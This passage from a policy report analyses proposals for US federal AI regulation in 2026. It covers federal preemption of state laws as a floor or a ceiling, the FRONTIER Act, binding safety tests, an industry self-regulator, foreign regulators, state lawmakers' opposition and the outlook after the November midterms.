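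Suppose the federal law requires an audit every six months but keeps the reports secret, while Illinois requires one a year and publishes a redacted version. A court that compared how strict the two laws were overall might strike down the Illinois one. A court that compared them provision by provision might keep the Illinois publication rule, leaving the developer with two audits a year and a published report.

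Congress could reduce this uncertainty by defining the test. Federal health-privacy rules under HIPAA leave "more stringent" state laws in force and list what makes a law more stringent, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. A similar list for AI could treat more frequent audits, earlier reports and wider publication as separate ways for a state law to be more stringent.

Who applies the test also matters. If the Under Secretary applied it, an administration that wanted one national standard could turn the floor back into a ceiling by ruling that few state laws were more protective. Courts are more independent but slower, and a developer would have to comply while waiting for a ruling or risk a penalty.

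A federal floor, which states could exceed, could still reduce the burden on industry. If the federal rule were as strict as the strictest state's, it could replace identical state duties without reducing protection. This would eliminate much of the duplicated paperwork. But states could still pass stricter laws the following year, and assurance against that is a large part of what supporters of preemption want.

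### Stronger tests, a larger institute or an industry body

Other proposals would change the testing itself. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Khan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed requiring developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model. Both plans would take power mainly from developers, and Congress could adopt either without preempting state law.

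A binding test needs a pass mark, however, and the joint tests showed that institutes are far from agreeing on one. A binding test also makes false alarms more harmful, because a single examiner with a veto could keep a safe model out of the whole country. An appeal to a second institute that uses different methods would reduce that risk but delay the release.

A larger institute without new powers would be much easier to accept, because no state or foreign authority would lose anything. But more money alone would not protect it from the kind of political interference it faced in 2026.

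An industry self-regulator would be a private body that the companies pay for and the government supervises. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) fills this role for American stockbrokers. It writes their rules and can expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Such a body could pay higher salaries than a government office and update its rules faster. But FINRA supervises thousands of firms, while a frontier AI body might have five large members. If they shared its budget equally, expelling one would cut its income by a fifth. The government supervisor would need its own experts to notice when the body was too lenient, so the shortage of government evaluators would remain.

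### What the proposals do about foreign authorities

Preemption binds only the states, so none of these designs would reduce the number of foreign regulators, but they would affect those regulators differently.

OpenAI's blueprint goes furthest in trying to make foreign oversight easier to comply with. It proposes common audit standards that work across jurisdictions and shared test methods developed through the network of safety institutes. Both are forms of reuse, which accounted for most of the possible savings identified earlier in this report, and neither depends on preemption.

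The FRONTIER Act covers other countries in less detail. Developers would have to explain how their frameworks use widely accepted international practices, which could help them write one framework for both the United States and the European Union. State attorneys general could request reports, but the sponsors' summary mentions no similar right for foreign governments. If an incident like the Medicare breach were reportable under the bill, the Under Secretary might learn of it within days, while the Australian government had still not been told.

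The emergency power could affect foreigners directly, because the Secretary could restrict a model for particular groups of people. However, the bill's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model mainly for evaluation, so an order against deployment might still allow the British institute to continue testing. June's export controls did not guarantee this.

A binding American test would leave foreign governments free to be stricter than the United States, but they could not easily be more permissive. The EU could still order a model off the European market after the US government approved it. If the US government blocked a model, people in other countries would probably not get it either, since the developer is American.

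An industry body could have members from several countries, but the European Commission could not hand its duties under the AI Act to such a body without new European legislation. Without that legislation, the Commission could at most accept the body's audits as evidence.

### The opponents' case

The June draft met broad opposition from both parties. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption clause. The group included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In their letter, the lawmakers warned that companies "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. They expected companies to argue that a law about privacy or children was really a law about developing models.

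This fear is reasonable, because the line between developing and using a model is blurred. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm applies to a product in use, but the company may have to retrain the model to comply. The July text partly addresses the objection by listing three subjects and expressly protecting laws for minors. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, then backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

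Some opponents reject any federal ceiling, and the narrower text still sets one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", and the same could be said of the July bill within its three subjects. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. His argument is stronger for AI than for slower-moving subjects, because a federal standard that was strict in 2027 could be weak by 2030. The July clause would bar states from adding duties even if Congress had not acted in the meantime.

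The July text would probably have barred the requirements for safety plans and 15-day incident reports in Utah's HB 286. The bill's plans for protecting children who use chatbots and its right for whistleblowers to sue would probably have survived. Under a federal floor, the survival of Utah's reporting rule would depend on the federal deadline. If federal law also allowed 15 days, Utah's rule would add no protection and could be preempted.

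EPIC's objection is partly about who may preempt state law. It rejects preemption by presidential order or agency statement, but its director, Butler, would accept a strong federal law. His position and the industry's are closer than they sound, since both want Congress to set a national standard. They disagree about how strict it should be and whether states may exceed it.

Opinion polls offer limited help in choosing between federal and state regulation. According to Hendrix, 65% of Americans in a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. As Hendrix summarizes it, the question did not distinguish between federal and state government, so people who want a strict federal law and people who want strict state laws would give the same answer.

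Poll results on preemption would depend heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents would probably support a national standard if the question borrowed the phrase "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" from one sponsor of the June draft, but oppose preemption if it asked whether Congress should stop states from protecting children. A useful question would describe a specific federal rule, name a stricter state rule, and ask whether the state should be allowed to keep its own.

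### After the midterms

The November elections made a ceiling less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56 to 44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with the revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The bill would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement.

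Trahan will need to reintroduce the bill, because unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins in January. Even with unanimous Democratic support, she would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end a filibuster. If the president vetoed the bill, an override would take at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans if every seat were filled and every member voted.

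A veto is quite possible. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes, and a federal floor would not give the president the single standard he asked for. Industry may also lose interest, since it would take on new federal duties without protection from stricter state ones. A compromise could set a ceiling on incident forms and reporting formats, where variation among states protects hardly anyone, in exchange for a floor on audits and safety duties.

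Keith reports that at the 1 December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be. States may act sooner, especially as Democrats have just won full control of six more state governments.
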